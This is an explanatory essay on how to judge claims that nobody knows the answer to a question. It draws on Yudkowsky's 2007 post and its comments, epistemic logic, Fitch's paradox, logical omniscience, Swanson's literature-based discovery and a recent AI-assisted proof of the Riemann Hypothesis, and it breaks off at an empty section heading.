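# How to tell that nobody currently knows the answer to a question

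## What it means to say that nobody knows, and why the claim is disputed

An ignorance claim is a statement that nobody, or nobody in some named group, now knows the answer to a given question. Scientists make such claims when they list the open problems of their field, and so does a doctor who tells a patient that nobody knows what causes a disease. The claim is logically awkward because one person with the answer is enough to make it false, and whoever makes it has met only a tiny part of the people who might have the answer. Philosophers of knowledge and epistemic logicians, who study reasoning about knowledge, have written about how anybody could be in a position to make such a claim, but much of the plain-language argument took place in a blog post and its comments.

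*No One Knows What Science Doesn't Know*, a 2007 post by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on artificial intelligence, begins at a family party where his uncle remarked that science still has no idea how gravity works. Yudkowsky answered that gravity is the curvature of spacetime, and his uncle said he had never heard of anything like that. The uncle had assumed that because he didn't know, nobody did. Yudkowsky traces this mistake to the conditions in which humans evolved. In a band of fewer than 200 hunter-gatherers without writing, what one member knew the others knew too, so somebody who had never heard an explanation of rain could reasonably conclude that nobody had one. That inference fails in a world of six billion people, the population in 2007. Nobody can learn more than a tiny fraction of what scientists have found out, and an answer missing from last week's journals may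 be in an unpublished draft. Yudkowsky concludes that no one alive "can say with certainty that science does not know a thing".

In the comments the argument met a test case: does anyone know how to build a Friendly AI, roughly an artificial intelligence that reliably acts for the good of humanity? A commenter called Nick took the view that one can know a field well enough to predict, with high confidence, that nobody currently has the answer to some question in it. Certainty was out of reach, but that was trivial. Yudkowsky replied that somebody might be putting the finishing touches to a quiet project at that very moment, and that this was "possible, though not at all probable". (Another commenter, Ken, raised the case of a person who has all the ingredients of an answer and has not noticed what follows from them.)

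The two positions barely conflict, because Yudkowsky denies certainty and Nick claims only high confidence, which Yudkowsky shares when he calls the quiet project improbable. Yudkowsky has also made sweeping claims of ignorance himself. In a 2016 comment at Econlib, an economics site, he agreed that "only probabilities matter", then wrote that he did not know when artificial general intelligence would arrive and made "the much stronger statement that nobody else has good knowledge either". He plainly had not asked everyone on Earth before making that claim. A later wiki summary of the essay, *No One Knows What Science Doesn't Know*, by Yudkowsky, Davis and Nesov, is also milder than the original, stating that it is "difficult to say" that science does not know something.

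Some disagreement remains because the 2007 essay also contains the line "No one knows anymore what no one knows", which goes further than denying certainty. It follows only if knowledge requires certainty, a standard hardly anybody applies to physicists or doctors. A commenter called Dmitri argued that physicists have observed a tiny share of the universe's electrons and still conclude, with good reason, that all of them carry the same charge. Similarly, he argued, somebody could ask a large number of neuroscientists about subjective consciousness and, if none had an explanation or had heard of a colleague with one, conclude that nobody has one. That conclusion would be justified even if it turned out to be false. On this view, the uncle's mistake was that he had not asked any scientists.

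The comparison with electrons makes Dmitri's survey look stronger than it is. Electrons are interchangeable, but a person who has just solved a famous problem is by definition unlike the rest of the sample, and one such person is enough to make the claim false. The survey still supports the claim because of its second question. A neuroscientist who reports on her colleagues extends the sample well beyond the people the surveyor met.

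The size of the world's population is also a weaker objection to saying "nobody knows" than the essay implies. Suppose that 300 people are working on a problem and that each independently has a one in 10,000 chance of holding an answer the others have not heard about. The chance that none of them does is 0.9999 to the power of 300, or about 97 per cent. Including the remaining billions hardly changes this figure, provided that people who have never worked on a problem almost never solve it. The uncle was wrong because he had missed progress that scientists had long since published, not because someone held a hidden answer. As another reader of the essay pointed out, such progress is easy to miss.

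### Who, what and when

Much of the dispute arises because people don't specify whom the claim covers. Dmitri observed that a sentence like "neuroscience has not yet explained subjective consciousness" is normally about a broad community of specialists, and that Yudkowsky had attacked it as if it covered every human being at the moment of speaking. An ignorance claim can cover one person, a profession, or everybody. The narrower the group, the easier the claim is to check and the less anyone can conclude from it. The uncle's sentence would have been false even if it covered only the guests at the party, since Yudkowsky's father, who has a doctorate in physics, was in the room. Anyone making such a claim today also has to state whether it covers machines, because an AI system can produce an answer before any person has read it.

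Whether nobody knows also depends on what counts as knowing. Wang (2016), in *Beyond knowing that*, lists the question words that ordinary speakers use with "know" (whether, what, how, why, who, where) and complains that logicians have worked mostly on "knowing that". For a yes-or-no question, the natural measure is knowing whether. A person knows whether a statement *p* is true if she knows that it is true or knows that it is false. Knowing that "*p* or not *p*" holds is not enough, since everybody knows that without investigating.

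Questions with "who" or "what" can mislead in a similar way. Write K for "the police know that" and M(x, b) for "x murdered b". Then K∃x M(x, b) means that the police know somebody murdered b, and ∃x K M(x, b) means that there is a particular person whom they know to be the murderer. The first can hold without the second, so "nobody knows who did it" is compatible with everybody knowing that somebody did. A true answer can also fail to identify anyone for the questioner, as when someone asks who gave the first speech and is told "the first speaker". Jaakko Hintikka, whose work founded epistemic logic, therefore required that the questioner also know who the person named in the answer is. Wang, who reports this as the conclusiveness condition, calls it debatable how widely it applies. Someone who claims that nobody knows the answer to a question should therefore describe in advance what an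 acceptable answer would look like, or opponents will offer one like "the first speaker" and treat the question as settled.

Knowing why something is true demands even more. *A Logic of Knowing Why* (Xu, Wang and Studer, 2016) treats it as knowing a fact together with an explanation of that fact. Even in mathematics, someone can know a fact without knowing its explanation. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) certified a computer-checked proof of that conjecture about the prime numbers, but Torres (2026) writes in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that the checks "do not explain the proof".

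The words "how" and "understand" cause the most trouble because people differ widely on how much explanation they require. One commenter under Yudkowsky's essay sided with the uncle on gravity, arguing that physicists can describe the result of the interaction but do not know its mechanism. Another had already replied that if an explanation fails whenever something beneath it is unexplained, then nobody knows how a windmill or a seesaw works either. The same dispute arose over Richard Feynman's 1965 remark, "I think I can safely say that nobody understands quantum mechanics". One reader thought Feynman was mistaken, since Hugh Everett had published his interpretation of the theory in 1957. Others answered that Feynman had very probably heard of Everett's work, and that he could fairly have meant the link between the equations and what experimenters observe, which was still a mystery. The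 readers largely agreed about what physicists could calculate, but disagreed about what "understands" means.

Finally, a claim that nobody knows something needs a date. Yudkowsky calls the absence of knowledge "a fragile and temporary condition" and compares it to the darkness in a closet whose door happens to be shut. An undated claim keeps circulating after somebody has found the answer, and readers can't tell that it is outdated.

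With all this filled in, the uncle could have truthfully said that in 2007 no physicist had an experimentally tested theory of gravity at the energies where quantum effects become strong. That claim specifies a group and a year, and a critic would know what to produce to refute it.

### Knowledge that no single person has

Even when the group is fixed, "nobody in it knows" has two readings. Read (1958) claims in *I, Pencil* that "not a single person on the face of this earth" knows how to make an ordinary pencil, although American factories were making about one and a half billion a year. The cedar came from northern California and Oregon and went to a mill in San Leandro, where workers cut it into slats, tinted them and dried them in kilns. The graphite came from Ceylon, and the factory mixed it with clay from Mississippi. The eraser contained a rubber-like substance that chemists made from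 rape-seed oil and sulfur chloride. Each part also depended on other trades, such as the steelmakers who supplied the loggers' saws. Read argues that the president of the pencil company and the graphite miner each contribute a tiny piece of know-how and differ only in which piece.

Read was arguing for free markets, but his observation does not depend on whether he was right about them. It is true only if one traces the parts back far enough. A competent craftsman who can buy graphite and cedar knows how to make a pencil in the everyday sense, but Read's claim holds for making one from nothing, including the saws and the ships.

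Logicians call what the pencil makers have between them distributed knowledge. Halpern and Moses (1990), writing about networks of computers in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, say that a group has distributed knowledge of a fact if someone who knew everything that each member knows would know that fact. In their example, one member knows ψ and another knows that ψ implies φ, so the group has distributed knowledge of φ even if neither member has ever thought of φ. They rank distributed knowledge as the weakest of several kinds of group knowledge. The next is "someone in the group knows", followed by "everyone in the group knows". The strongest is common knowledge, where everyone knows, everyone knows that everyone knows, and so on without end. Each kind implies all the weaker ones.

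Denying a lower rung of the ladder is a stronger claim than denying a higher one. "Nobody in the group knows" denies the second rung but not the bottom one, so the members may still hold the answer in pieces. The claim that they would lack the answer even if they pooled everything they know is much stronger and needs much stronger evidence. Halpern and Moses give an example from computing. When processes on a network are stuck waiting for one another, the machines together hold enough information to show it, even if no single machine has all of it. A detection program gathers the pieces so that at least one machine has the answer, a step they call fact discovery.

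The pencil fits the definition only loosely. Halpern and Moses deal with facts from which further facts follow, while Read deals mostly with skills, and a logger may be unable to put into words what he does with a saw. Philosophers still argue over whether knowing how to do something is a kind of knowing that something is true. Logicians have a related worry about information that members of a group have but cannot express. *Varieties of Distributed Knowledge* (2025) compares rival definitions and considers two agents who could settle a question together although neither can state, in the language of epistemic logic, what separates the possibilities. The pencil still shows that people can make something by the billion even though no single person knows how to make it, so the lack of such a person is no evidence that people cannot make it.

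*Resolving Distributed Knowledge* (Ågotnes and Wáng, 2016) shows that the standard formal definition of distributed knowledge does not match the usual informal description. *Varieties of Distributed Knowledge* describes it as what the members of a group could learn if they pooled what they know, as do most informal accounts. Suppose Ann knows that the bridge is closed and that Bob has not heard. Ann and Bob then have distributed knowledge of the sentence "the bridge is closed and Bob does not know it", because Ann already knows it. But they can never both know it, because the second half becomes false once Ann tells Bob. Ågotnes and Wáng conclude that the standard definition describes the world as it was before anybody spoke, and they introduce a separate operator for what holds after the members have shared everything.

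### Unknown and unknowable

Ann's sentence, extended from Bob to all of humanity, is the core of a well-known argument about the limits of knowledge. The logician Frederic Fitch published the argument in 1963. He learned it in 1945 from an anonymous referee, whom researchers identified sixty years later as Alonzo Church. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitch's Paradox of Knowability* (2002) sets it out line by line. Let *p* be any statement, such as "the number of trees on Earth at noon today is even". The argument shows that nobody can know "*p* is true and nobody ever knows *p*".

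1. Suppose that somebody does know it: K(*p* and not-K*p*).
2. Whoever knows that two things are both true knows each of them. So K*p*, and also K(not-K*p*).
3. Whatever anybody knows is true. Since somebody knows that not-K*p*, it is the case that not-K*p*.
4. Now K*p* and not-K*p* both hold. That is a contradiction, so the supposition in step 1 is false.
5. The refutation used no fact about trees or about anything else in the world, only logic and two principles about knowledge. It therefore holds in every possible situation, and nobody could ever know the conjunction.

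Philosophers care about this mainly because it threatens the thesis that every truth is knowable. If even one truth *p* remains forever unknown, then "*p*, and nobody ever knows *p*" is an unknowable truth, by step 5. So anybody who holds that all truths are knowable must accept that every truth is known by somebody at some time, which is absurd. Philosophers disagree about how to respond. Timothy Williamson regards the result as an embarrassment to certain theories of truth, not a paradox. Robert Nozick denied the principle in step 2, but Williamson and Mark Jago have built versions of the argument that don't need it. JC Beall would allow some contradictions about knowledge to be true, which undercuts the later steps. The most common change of logic is to adopt intuitionistic logic, which rejects the inference from "not not *p*" to "*p*". This leaves steps 1 to 4 intact and blocks only the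 final move to "every truth is known by somebody at some time".

Whether an ignorance claim survives Fitch's argument depends on its wording. Raleigh, in *What can we know about unanswerable questions?*, separates being ignorant *of the fact* that *p*, which requires *p* to be true, from being ignorant *whether* *p*, which means knowing neither that *p* nor that not-*p*. A person can never know that she is in the first state about a particular *p*, but she can know that she is in the second, and the same goes for humanity. Fitch's argument fails at step 4 when applied to "nobody knows that *p* and nobody knows that not-*p*". Step 3 still gives not-K*p*, but the speaker has not asserted *p*, so there is no K*p* to contradict it. For example, if nobody has counted the trees, one can know that nobody knows whether their number is even, but one cannot know that it is even and that nobody knows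 this. Ignorance claims are therefore claims about a question, and a speaker who also gives the answer contradicts himself.

Fitch's K covers knowledge at any time, and a claim that nobody knows something at a particular time is easier to accept. In the nineteenth century, the philosopher Auguste Comte declared that people could never learn what the stars consist of. The stars contained hydrogen when he wrote, and nobody knew it. Nobody could have known both facts together then, but any student of astronomy now knows that both were true.

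The argument does not make *p* itself unknowable either. *To Be Announced* (2020), a study of the logic of public announcements, includes the principle that an agent can always learn whether a simple statement of fact is true, because somebody could announce the answer. If somebody announces that the number of trees is even, everybody knows it, and the statement that nobody knows it becomes false. *Taming Fitch's and Humberstone's Paradoxes* (2026) resolves the puzzle along these lines, holding that "*p*" and "nobody knows *p*" may each be knowable, but the two joined together are not.

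Raleigh lists several other reasons why an answer might be out of reach, then sets them aside. No signal can have reached us from an event so distant that its light has not had time to arrive. Alan Turing and others proved that certain problems have no general method of solution. In chaotic systems, small measurement errors ruin long forecasts. A person who says that nobody yet knows the answer to a question is not claiming that any of these obstacles applies. The claim is only about what people know now, and showing that nobody can know requires a separate argument.

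People who skip that argument have been proved wrong. One of Charles Sanders Peirce's examples is Comte, whom spectroscopy refuted within a generation. The philosopher Nicholas Rescher later gave a reason to expect such mistakes. Future scientists will work with concepts that nobody has thought of yet, just as Aristotle could not have considered a question in quantum electrodynamics, so nobody today can tell that a specific scientific question will stay unanswered forever. Raleigh finds this at least plausible, but notes that Rescher also said science will never settle whether any permanently unanswerable questions exist. That seems to be an example of the kind of question Rescher held nobody could identify. Raleigh turns this into a proof. Suppose somebody knew that the question "Is there a specific empirical question that we can know nobody will ever answer?" would never be answered. That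 person would have found an instance, so the answer would be yes, and the question would be settled after all. Therefore nobody can know that it will remain open, even if it does.

Rescher's reasoning applies only to claims about future knowledge. It gives no reason to doubt a claim about what people know today, because we can find out what physicists know now without foreseeing the concepts of the next century. The case of nuclear energy, which Raleigh takes from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, shows the difference. In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, perhaps the leading nuclear physicist of his time, dismissed the idea of drawing power from the transformation of atoms as "moonshine". Leo Szilard read the remark in a newspaper the next day, went for a walk and conceived the neutron chain reaction. Russell describes the problem as essentially solved from that point. That is generous,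 because Szilard had a mechanism but no element known to sustain it, and physicists discovered the fission of uranium only at the end of 1938. If Rutherford had said only that nobody yet knew how to do it, he would have been right on the day he spoke. Whether he would still have been right a day later depends on how complete a method must be before someone counts as knowing how.

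## Checking whether the answer already follows from what people know

Szilard came up with the idea of a chain reaction on a walk, by thinking about published physics rather than making a measurement. Somebody else who had read the same journals might have got there first. Ken raised a similar possibility in the comments under *No One Knows What Science Doesn't Know*, when he objected to Nick's confidence about Friendly AI. He suggested that a person working on something unrelated might know all the necessary facts and not see what they implied. Some inorganic chemist, he wrote, might know the cure for cancer without realizing it because she takes no interest in biochemistry. If such people exist, asking every expert in the world is not enough, since someone who knew the facts but hadn't seen what they implied would sincerely answer no.

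Yudkowsky replied that "logical ignorance is still ignorance". A person can know some premises without knowing everything that follows from them. Otherwise, he argued, he would know a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, since he knew the axioms of mathematics and a proof follows from them, but he did not know one.

People are empirically ignorant of an answer when they lack an observation or fact needed to reach it, as when nobody has counted the trees. They are logically ignorant of it when it follows from what they already know but they haven't worked it out.

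Ken objected that a proof is a chain of *n* statements, each leading to the next, and a person who knows the axioms may not have all *n*. He also complained that Yudkowsky was assuming the Riemann Hypothesis to be true, which no one knew in 2007. Ken had meant a different case, in which someone has all *n* statements in the right order because she needed them for another problem, but has never heard of the hypothesis.

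The complaint about truth was fair at the time but no longer applies. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof he had found with Anthropic's model Claude. It is written in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. The proof used no experiment or observation, so Yudkowsky was right in 2007 when he said that he lacked reasoning.

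Ken's point about the missing statements shows that he and Yudkowsky meant different things by "ingredients". Yudkowsky meant axioms, and Ken meant finished intermediate results. A great deal of work can separate the two. Rubinstein's check covered 1,484,729 declarations, the definitions and proved statements on which the theorems rest. If one person has only the axioms and another has all but the last line of a proof, neither knows the answer, but the second could find it the same day. Anyone predicting how long a question will stay open should therefore consider whether someone is already that close.

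Ken granted that the woman with the complete proof would still have a form of logical ignorance, but he conceded too much. If the last line of her proof is the Riemann Hypothesis, she knows that it is true, even if she has never heard its name, and so "nobody knows whether the Riemann Hypothesis is true" is false. She is still ignorant only if her last line is some other statement from which the hypothesis follows. It is easy to stop one step short like this, because the hypothesis is equivalent to several statements that look nothing like it. One is an inequality about the divisors of whole numbers, and somebody could prove it without recognising that she had settled the hypothesis. A survey that mentions only the name "Riemann Hypothesis" would miss her in either case. On a smaller scale, mathematicians have found answers to some of Paul Erdős's problems in passing remarks in old papers.

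### Logical omniscience

Yudkowsky's principle conflicts with the standard logic of knowledge, even though it sounds like common sense. Hintikka based that logic, in 1962, on possible worlds, which are complete ways that things could be. A person knows a statement if it is true in every world consistent with her information. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019) gives the example of Zoe, who cannot see into a yard but hears a hen clucking there. The yard may also contain a dog that never barks. Her information is consistent with a world that has a hen and a dog and a world that has only a hen. Since the hen is in both worlds and the dog is in only one, she knows that there is a hen but not whether there is a dog.

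Now let *p* be anything Zoe knows and let *q* be any logical consequence of *p*, however remote.

1. Zoe knows *p*, so *p* is true in every world that her information leaves open.
2. Since *q* follows from *p*, no possible world makes *p* true and *q* false.
3. So *q* is true in every world that her information leaves open.
4. By the definition of knowing, Zoe knows *q*.

The axioms give the same result without referring to worlds. Under one rule of the logic, a knower knows every theorem, so Zoe has K(*p* → *q*). An axiom then lets us derive K*q* from K(*p* → *q*) and K*p*.

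If people know everything that follows from what they know, then everyone who knew the axioms of mathematics in 2007 also knew every theorem those axioms imply, including the Riemann Hypothesis if it is one. Philosophers call this the problem of logical omniscience. A model that makes this assumption allows people to be ignorant of empirical facts, such as facts about dogs, but not of logical or mathematical ones, such as facts about prime numbers. In such a model, the claim that nobody knows whether some provable statement is true is always false.

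Hintikka saw the difficulty himself, and wrote in the same book that one may not infer that a man knows *q* merely because he knows *p* and *q* follows, since he "may fail to see that p entails q". He first responded by changing the vocabulary. Somebody who knows the axioms and denies a distant theorem is neither irrational nor dishonest, so Hintikka called the denial "indefensible" instead of inconsistent. Critics objected that this treats a limit on the person's reasoning as a defect in the statement. In 1978 he proposed a more technical answer, letting people treat as possible some worlds that contain a hidden contradiction. A number theorist in 2007 could imagine the Riemann Hypothesis failing. No consistent world with her axioms was like that, but she had no means of detecting the contradiction. If logicians admit such impossible worlds without restriction, knowledge stops obeying any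 logical principles, so they have to add conditions on which ones to allow. *Hintikka and Cresswell on Logical Omniscience* (Jago 2006) argues that both of Hintikka's responses fail.

Ronald Fagin and Joseph Halpern's awareness logic keeps the possible worlds unchanged and reinterprets K as *implicit* knowledge, which includes everything that follows from a person's information. A person knows a statement *explicitly* when they know it implicitly and are aware of it. Someone can be aware of *p* without being aware of *q*, even when *q* follows from *p*, so explicit knowledge does not automatically extend to all consequences.

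How well this works depends on what "aware" means. If it means having heard of the statement, awareness logic explains why people fail to know consequences that have never crossed their minds. It doesn't explain Yudkowsky's case, because he had certainly heard of the Riemann Hypothesis and so would have known it explicitly. To cover his case, "aware" has to mean something closer to having worked out that the statement is true, but then the definition provides most of the explanation, rather than the logic. A newer proposal, *The Fundamental Problem of Logical Omniscience* (Hawke, Özgün and Berto, 2019), gives each sentence a topic as well as conditions under which it is true, so two sentences can be true in the same worlds and still differ in content. This separates a theorem about primes from a fact about hens, but it is less obvious how it would help with somebody who has thought about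 primes all her life and is missing one proof. Philosophers have not settled the matter, and Estrup (2025), in *The problem of logical omniscience*, argues that the problem is broader and deeper than they have usually thought.

People who say "nobody knows" are normally denying only explicit knowledge of the answer. To deny implicit knowledge as well, they would have to claim that the answer does not follow from anything people know. In mathematics, this means that the accepted axioms neither prove nor refute the statement. Logicians have established this for some questions, but it takes a proof, and failing to find an answer is not enough.

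### Probabilities for statements that nobody has proved

Probability theory has its own version of the problem. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, illustrate it with the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, it follows from arithmetic, so 1 + 1 = 2 cannot be true without it. Under the laws of probability, a claim is at least as probable as anything that implies it. A perfectly rational reasoner who is certain that 1 + 1 = 2 must then be certain of the digit too, before calculating anything. Yet a sensible person who has not looked it up would put the chance at about one in ten.

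The philosopher Ian Hacking suggested in 1967 that the rule should apply to a reasoner only once she has proved that A implies B. That allows her to be unsure of the digit. But as Garrabrant and colleagues point out, it does not specify what probability she should give the claim before she finds the proof, when she may suspect a connection she can't prove.

Their answer, set out at greater length in *Logical Induction* (2016), treats a reasoner's probabilities as prices in a market. Each mathematical statement has a share that pays one dollar if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. A probability of 30 per cent means the reasoner will buy or sell the share for 30 cents. A theorem prover slowly adds to a list of established statements, while traders, which are computer programs, buy and sell at the reasoner's prices day after day. A trader exploits the market if its possible winnings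 grow without limit while its possible losses stay bounded. The reasoner is a *logical inductor* if no trader that runs in a reasonable time (technically, polynomial time) can exploit it.

Suppose the reasoner priced "this digit is a 7" at 30 cents for one distant digit of π after another. A trader who sold every such share would collect 30 cents each time and pay out a dollar about one time in ten, for an average profit of 20 cents a share. Since the profits would never stop, a reasoner who kept those prices would not be a logical inductor. A logical inductor's prices have to settle near ten cents, unless there is a quick way to predict the digits, in which case the prices have to reflect that too. The price of any single statement also has to settle eventually, because if it swung up and down forever, a trader could keep buying low and selling high.

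The reasoner can be ignorant because the traders' computing time is limited. Under older theories of rational betting, a reasoner was rational only if nobody could ever sell her a set of bets that was certain to lose. A bookmaker who knows one theorem that she doesn't can sell her such a set, so only a logically omniscient reasoner could meet that standard. Garrabrant and colleagues require only that the reasoner be safe against traders that cannot calculate for too long, and they prove that a computer program can achieve this.

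With probabilities of this kind, a mathematician can say that nobody knows whether a statement is true and also that it is very probably true. Garrabrant and colleagues mention that when Yitang Zhang proved a bound on the gaps between prime numbers, they felt tempted to raise their confidence in the twin prime conjecture, even though he had not proved it.

The theory helps less with deciding whether to claim that nobody knows the answer. Its guarantees concern the long run, and a trader may win any finite amount along the way, so the reasoner has no assurance that today's price for a particular conjecture is a good one. The price is also the probability that the conjecture is true, not the probability that somebody has a proof. A conjecture can be 99 per cent probable for a century without being proved.

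### Undiscovered public knowledge

Ken's chemist was imaginary, but Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, found a similar case in the medical literature of the 1980s. The facts needed to reach the answer had been published, but apparently nobody had combined them.

People with Raynaud's phenomenon have attacks, often set off by cold, in which the blood vessels in their fingers narrow and blood stops flowing. According to *A systematic review on literature-based discovery workflow*, Swanson went through the titles of two bodies of research by hand. From the articles on Raynaud's, he learned that patients tend to have thick (viscous) blood and platelets that clump easily. From the articles on fish oil, he learned that eicosapentaenoic acid, a fatty acid in the oil, reduces both viscosity and clumping. He combined the two findings and proposed that fish oil might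 help people with Raynaud's. In a 1989 letter to an information-science journal, *Verification of Results That Logically Related Noninteractive Literatures Are Potential Sources*, Swanson dates the full medical argument to 1986 and describes the hypothesis as "not previously proposed".

Swanson called such cases "undiscovered public knowledge". *Conceptual biology, hypothesis discovery, and text mining* explains this as published knowledge that goes unnoticed because researchers in separate fields are unaware of one another. The review also describes the method he later developed with Neil Smalheiser. A researcher starts with two topics, A and C, here fish oil and Raynaud's, and searches for each in the titles in MEDLINE, a database of medical articles. The researcher then lists the terms B that appear in both sets of titles, such as blood viscosity. If some articles connect A with B, others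 connect B with C, and no article belongs to both groups, A and C may have a link that nobody has noticed. Swanson also used this approach to connect magnesium with migraine, and the hormone somatomedin C with the amino acid arginine.

The fish-oil case resembles distributed knowledge, because researchers in two fields each knew half of the argument, but the two halves together don't prove that fish oil treats Raynaud's. Thick blood might be a result of Raynaud's rather than a cause, in which case thinning it wouldn't reduce the attacks. The effect might also be too small to matter at any dose a patient could swallow. The two literatures together showed that fish oil was worth testing, but only a trial could show whether it worked. Similarly, a chemist who works out a cure for cancer from things she already knows has only a hypothesis until somebody tries it in patients.

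Researchers at Albany Medical College tested fish oil in a double-blind trial, described in *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989). The 32 patients took 12 capsules a day of either fish oil or olive oil, the placebo. The researchers cooled the patients' hands in water baths and timed how long blood took to stop flowing in one finger. In the fish-oil group, the median time rose from 31.3 minutes to 46.5 minutes after six weeks. Among patients with primary Raynaud's, which occurs without an underlying disease, five of the 11 who took fish oil could no longer be made to have an attack at the six-week or 12-week visit, compared with one of the nine who took olive oil. Patients with secondary Raynaud's, which accompanies diseases such as scleroderma, did not benefit.

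This result is encouraging for Swanson, but the evidence is weak. The trial report gives a *p*-value of 0.05 for the comparison of five in 11 with one in nine. By an exact calculation, if the same six patients would have lost their attacks on either oil, chance alone would have put at least five of them in the fish-oil group about 12 per cent of the time. Swanson's letter, written when only a conference abstract was available, quotes the Albany researchers as saying that fish oil "may improve tolerance to cold exposure" in patients with Raynaud's, and concludes that the result supports his main point. The full paper reports the benefit only for the primary form. Later retellings omit both the "may" and the restriction. *Supervised Learning Based Hypothesis Generation from Biomedical Literature*, for example, states that medical experiments verified the hypothesis two years later.

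Swanson's main point, that separate literatures can contain ideas their authors have missed, needs much less support than the medical claim. It would hold even if fish oil turned out to be useless, because doctors had the information to form a reasonable hypothesis and were not discussing it. His phrase "not previously proposed" is also a claim about what people didn't know. He could support it by searching published work, but the search would miss a rheumatologist who had the same idea and never wrote it down.

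The case also weakens the argument for ignoring the billions of people who have never worked on a problem. Swanson was not a physician and would not have been on any list of Raynaud's researchers. Outsiders rarely answer hard technical questions, but they have a better chance when the answer consists of two published findings, because they can find it by reading both literatures.

Before saying that nobody knows the answer to a question, one can use Swanson's method to check whether the answer can be assembled from the literature. This is feasible for a single question and a short chain, but a full check is not feasible because there are too many combinations. A library that covers 1,000 topics has 499,500 pairs of topics, and every extra link in the chain multiplies the combinations. Swanson's argument had one link between fish oil and Raynaud's, while a serious mathematical proof may have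 thousands.

### Why the absence of a logical answer is harder to check

Somebody who wanted to know in 1985 whether anyone had tested fish oil on Raynaud's patients had a reasonable chance of finding out. A trial needs patients, capsules, equipment and several months. The people who fund it, staff it and enrol in it all know about it, and the Albany researchers presented their results at a conference before the full article came out. Empirical answers usually leave evidence like this because somebody has to make the observation. If no existing instrument can make it, an outsider can be quite sure that nobody has the answer. Swanson's hypothesis, by contrast, needed only one person reading in a library, and until he published it there was nothing for anyone else to find.

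The Riemann Hypothesis is a more extreme case. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives Alpöge's timeline, which begins on 6 October 2026, when OpenAI announced a result that became one of the starting points, and ends with the proof on 16 November. Alpöge released the proof on 20 November. During those four days, any number theorist who told a class that nobody knew whether the hypothesis was true was wrong. She could not have found this out from journals or colleagues at other universities, because only Alpöge and the few people he had told knew about the proof. Nor was it obvious to outsiders that the answer was close. One of the proof's ingredients had been public for six weeks by the time of the release, yet a week before the release, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus still expected a resolution around 2035. Mowshowitz thinks that many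 of them had not updated their numbers, and that the real expectation was somewhat earlier, though nowhere near 2026.

Mowshowitz also reproduces an estimate from Claude, which put the chance of such an effort succeeding within a 40-day window at 0.05 per cent. He thinks Claude's biggest mistake was not considering why somebody was asking. A very specific question about whether a problem could be solved this month is some evidence that it already has been. Where a question came from can therefore help in judging whether anybody knows the answer, particularly when there would be no other sign that somebody had found it.

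Ignorance ends quickly once a formal proof is public. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified Alpöge's 17 million lines a day after he released them, and by then dozens of people had compiled the code themselves. The fish-oil hypothesis did not get its first trial, a small one, for about two years. So a claim that nobody knows the answer to a mathematical question is most likely to be wrong in the short period before publication, while such a claim about a medical question can stay true for years after someone has guessed the answer correctly.

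The contrast between empirical and logical questions is one of degree. Some empirical questions can be answered from data that somebody collected for another purpose, with an analysis that one person could do in an evening. A question about the stars may need no new telescope if an archive holds the relevant images. Some logical questions, however, take so much computing that few organisations could afford to work out the answers, and a researcher can ask those organisations.

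For some logical questions, we can be nearly certain both that the answer follows from what people know and that nobody has it. Anyone who knows the definition of π can, in principle, calculate any of its digits. But if a digit lies far beyond what existing computers could reach by known methods, then nobody has calculated it, barring a shortcut that mathematicians have missed. We can be confident of this because we know roughly how much work the calculation would take. Nobody had such an estimate for the Riemann Hypothesis. Before there was a proof, mathematicians could not tell whether the shortest one would fill ten pages or a million, or whether someone would think of the missing idea the next morning.

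## Judging whether you would have heard of an answer

People who say that nobody knows something have rarely done a survey like the one Dmitri proposed. Usually they haven't heard of an answer and assume that they would have. A number theorist who told her class that the Riemann Hypothesis was still open, just before Alpöge released his proof, would have been reasoning this way, as was Yudkowsky's uncle when he talked about gravity. She had good reason to expect to hear of a proof, but he did not follow physics.

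The philosopher Sanford Goldberg took the inference as the title of an essay, *If that were true I would have heard about it by now* (2011). How good the inference is depends on what he calls coverage, the degree to which a person's sources would find and pass on an answer if one existed. Pedersen and Kallestrup (2013), in *The epistemology of absence-based inference*, list the five conditions he sets. For the question of whether anybody has an answer, they come to this:

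1. The person relies on sources that look into questions of this kind.
2. Those sources would reliably learn of an answer and report it.
3. Enough time has passed for the report to arrive.
4. No report has arrived.
5. The person would have taken in a report if there had been one.

The number theorist's reasoning fails only the third condition. The uncle's reasoning fails the fifth, because teachers and journalists had been explaining the answer for decades and he had not taken it in. Pedersen and Kallestrup also agree with another philosopher, Axel Gelfert, that news has to spread beyond whoever first picks it up. For example, a reporter informs a global agency, which supplies a national one. If any of them fails to pass the news on, the reader hears nothing, just as if nothing had happened.

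The same person can have good coverage of one question and poor coverage of another. Levy (2026), in *Social Epistemic Warrant?*, imagines a YouTube video claiming that a doubling of carbon dioxide would warm the planet by between 2.45 and 3.98 degrees, when the accepted range is 2.5 to 4. A viewer can't reject this claim on the ground that she would have heard of it, because no newspaper would report so small a revision. She also can't use that reasoning to reject a video that moves the Bronze Age eruption of Santorini from about 1600 BCE to 2500 BCE, because few people outside archaeology would hear of even so large a revision. Levy concludes that lay people have coverage for the broad outlines of subjects that matter to public policy, but not for fine details or obscure topics. Most unanswered questions in science are obscure, so a lay person who says that nobody knows the answer to one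 of them is often relying on coverage she doesn't have. She may not notice, because coverage depends on how reliable her sources are, and Levy points out that people with bad sources may feel as sure of them as people with good ones.

Levy argues mainly against Hrishikesh Joshi, who holds that lay people can trust experts only if the experts publicly answer even poor objections. Levy replies that lay people couldn't judge the answers any better than the objections. In his view, they need to be justified in believing that experts would have addressed the objection if it were worth addressing, that they would have changed their minds if it were good enough, and that the public would have heard about the change. By the same reasoning, if a stranger announces that he has solved a famous problem and no expert responds, the lack of response counts against him only if experts would have looked at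 his solution.

### When absence of evidence counts

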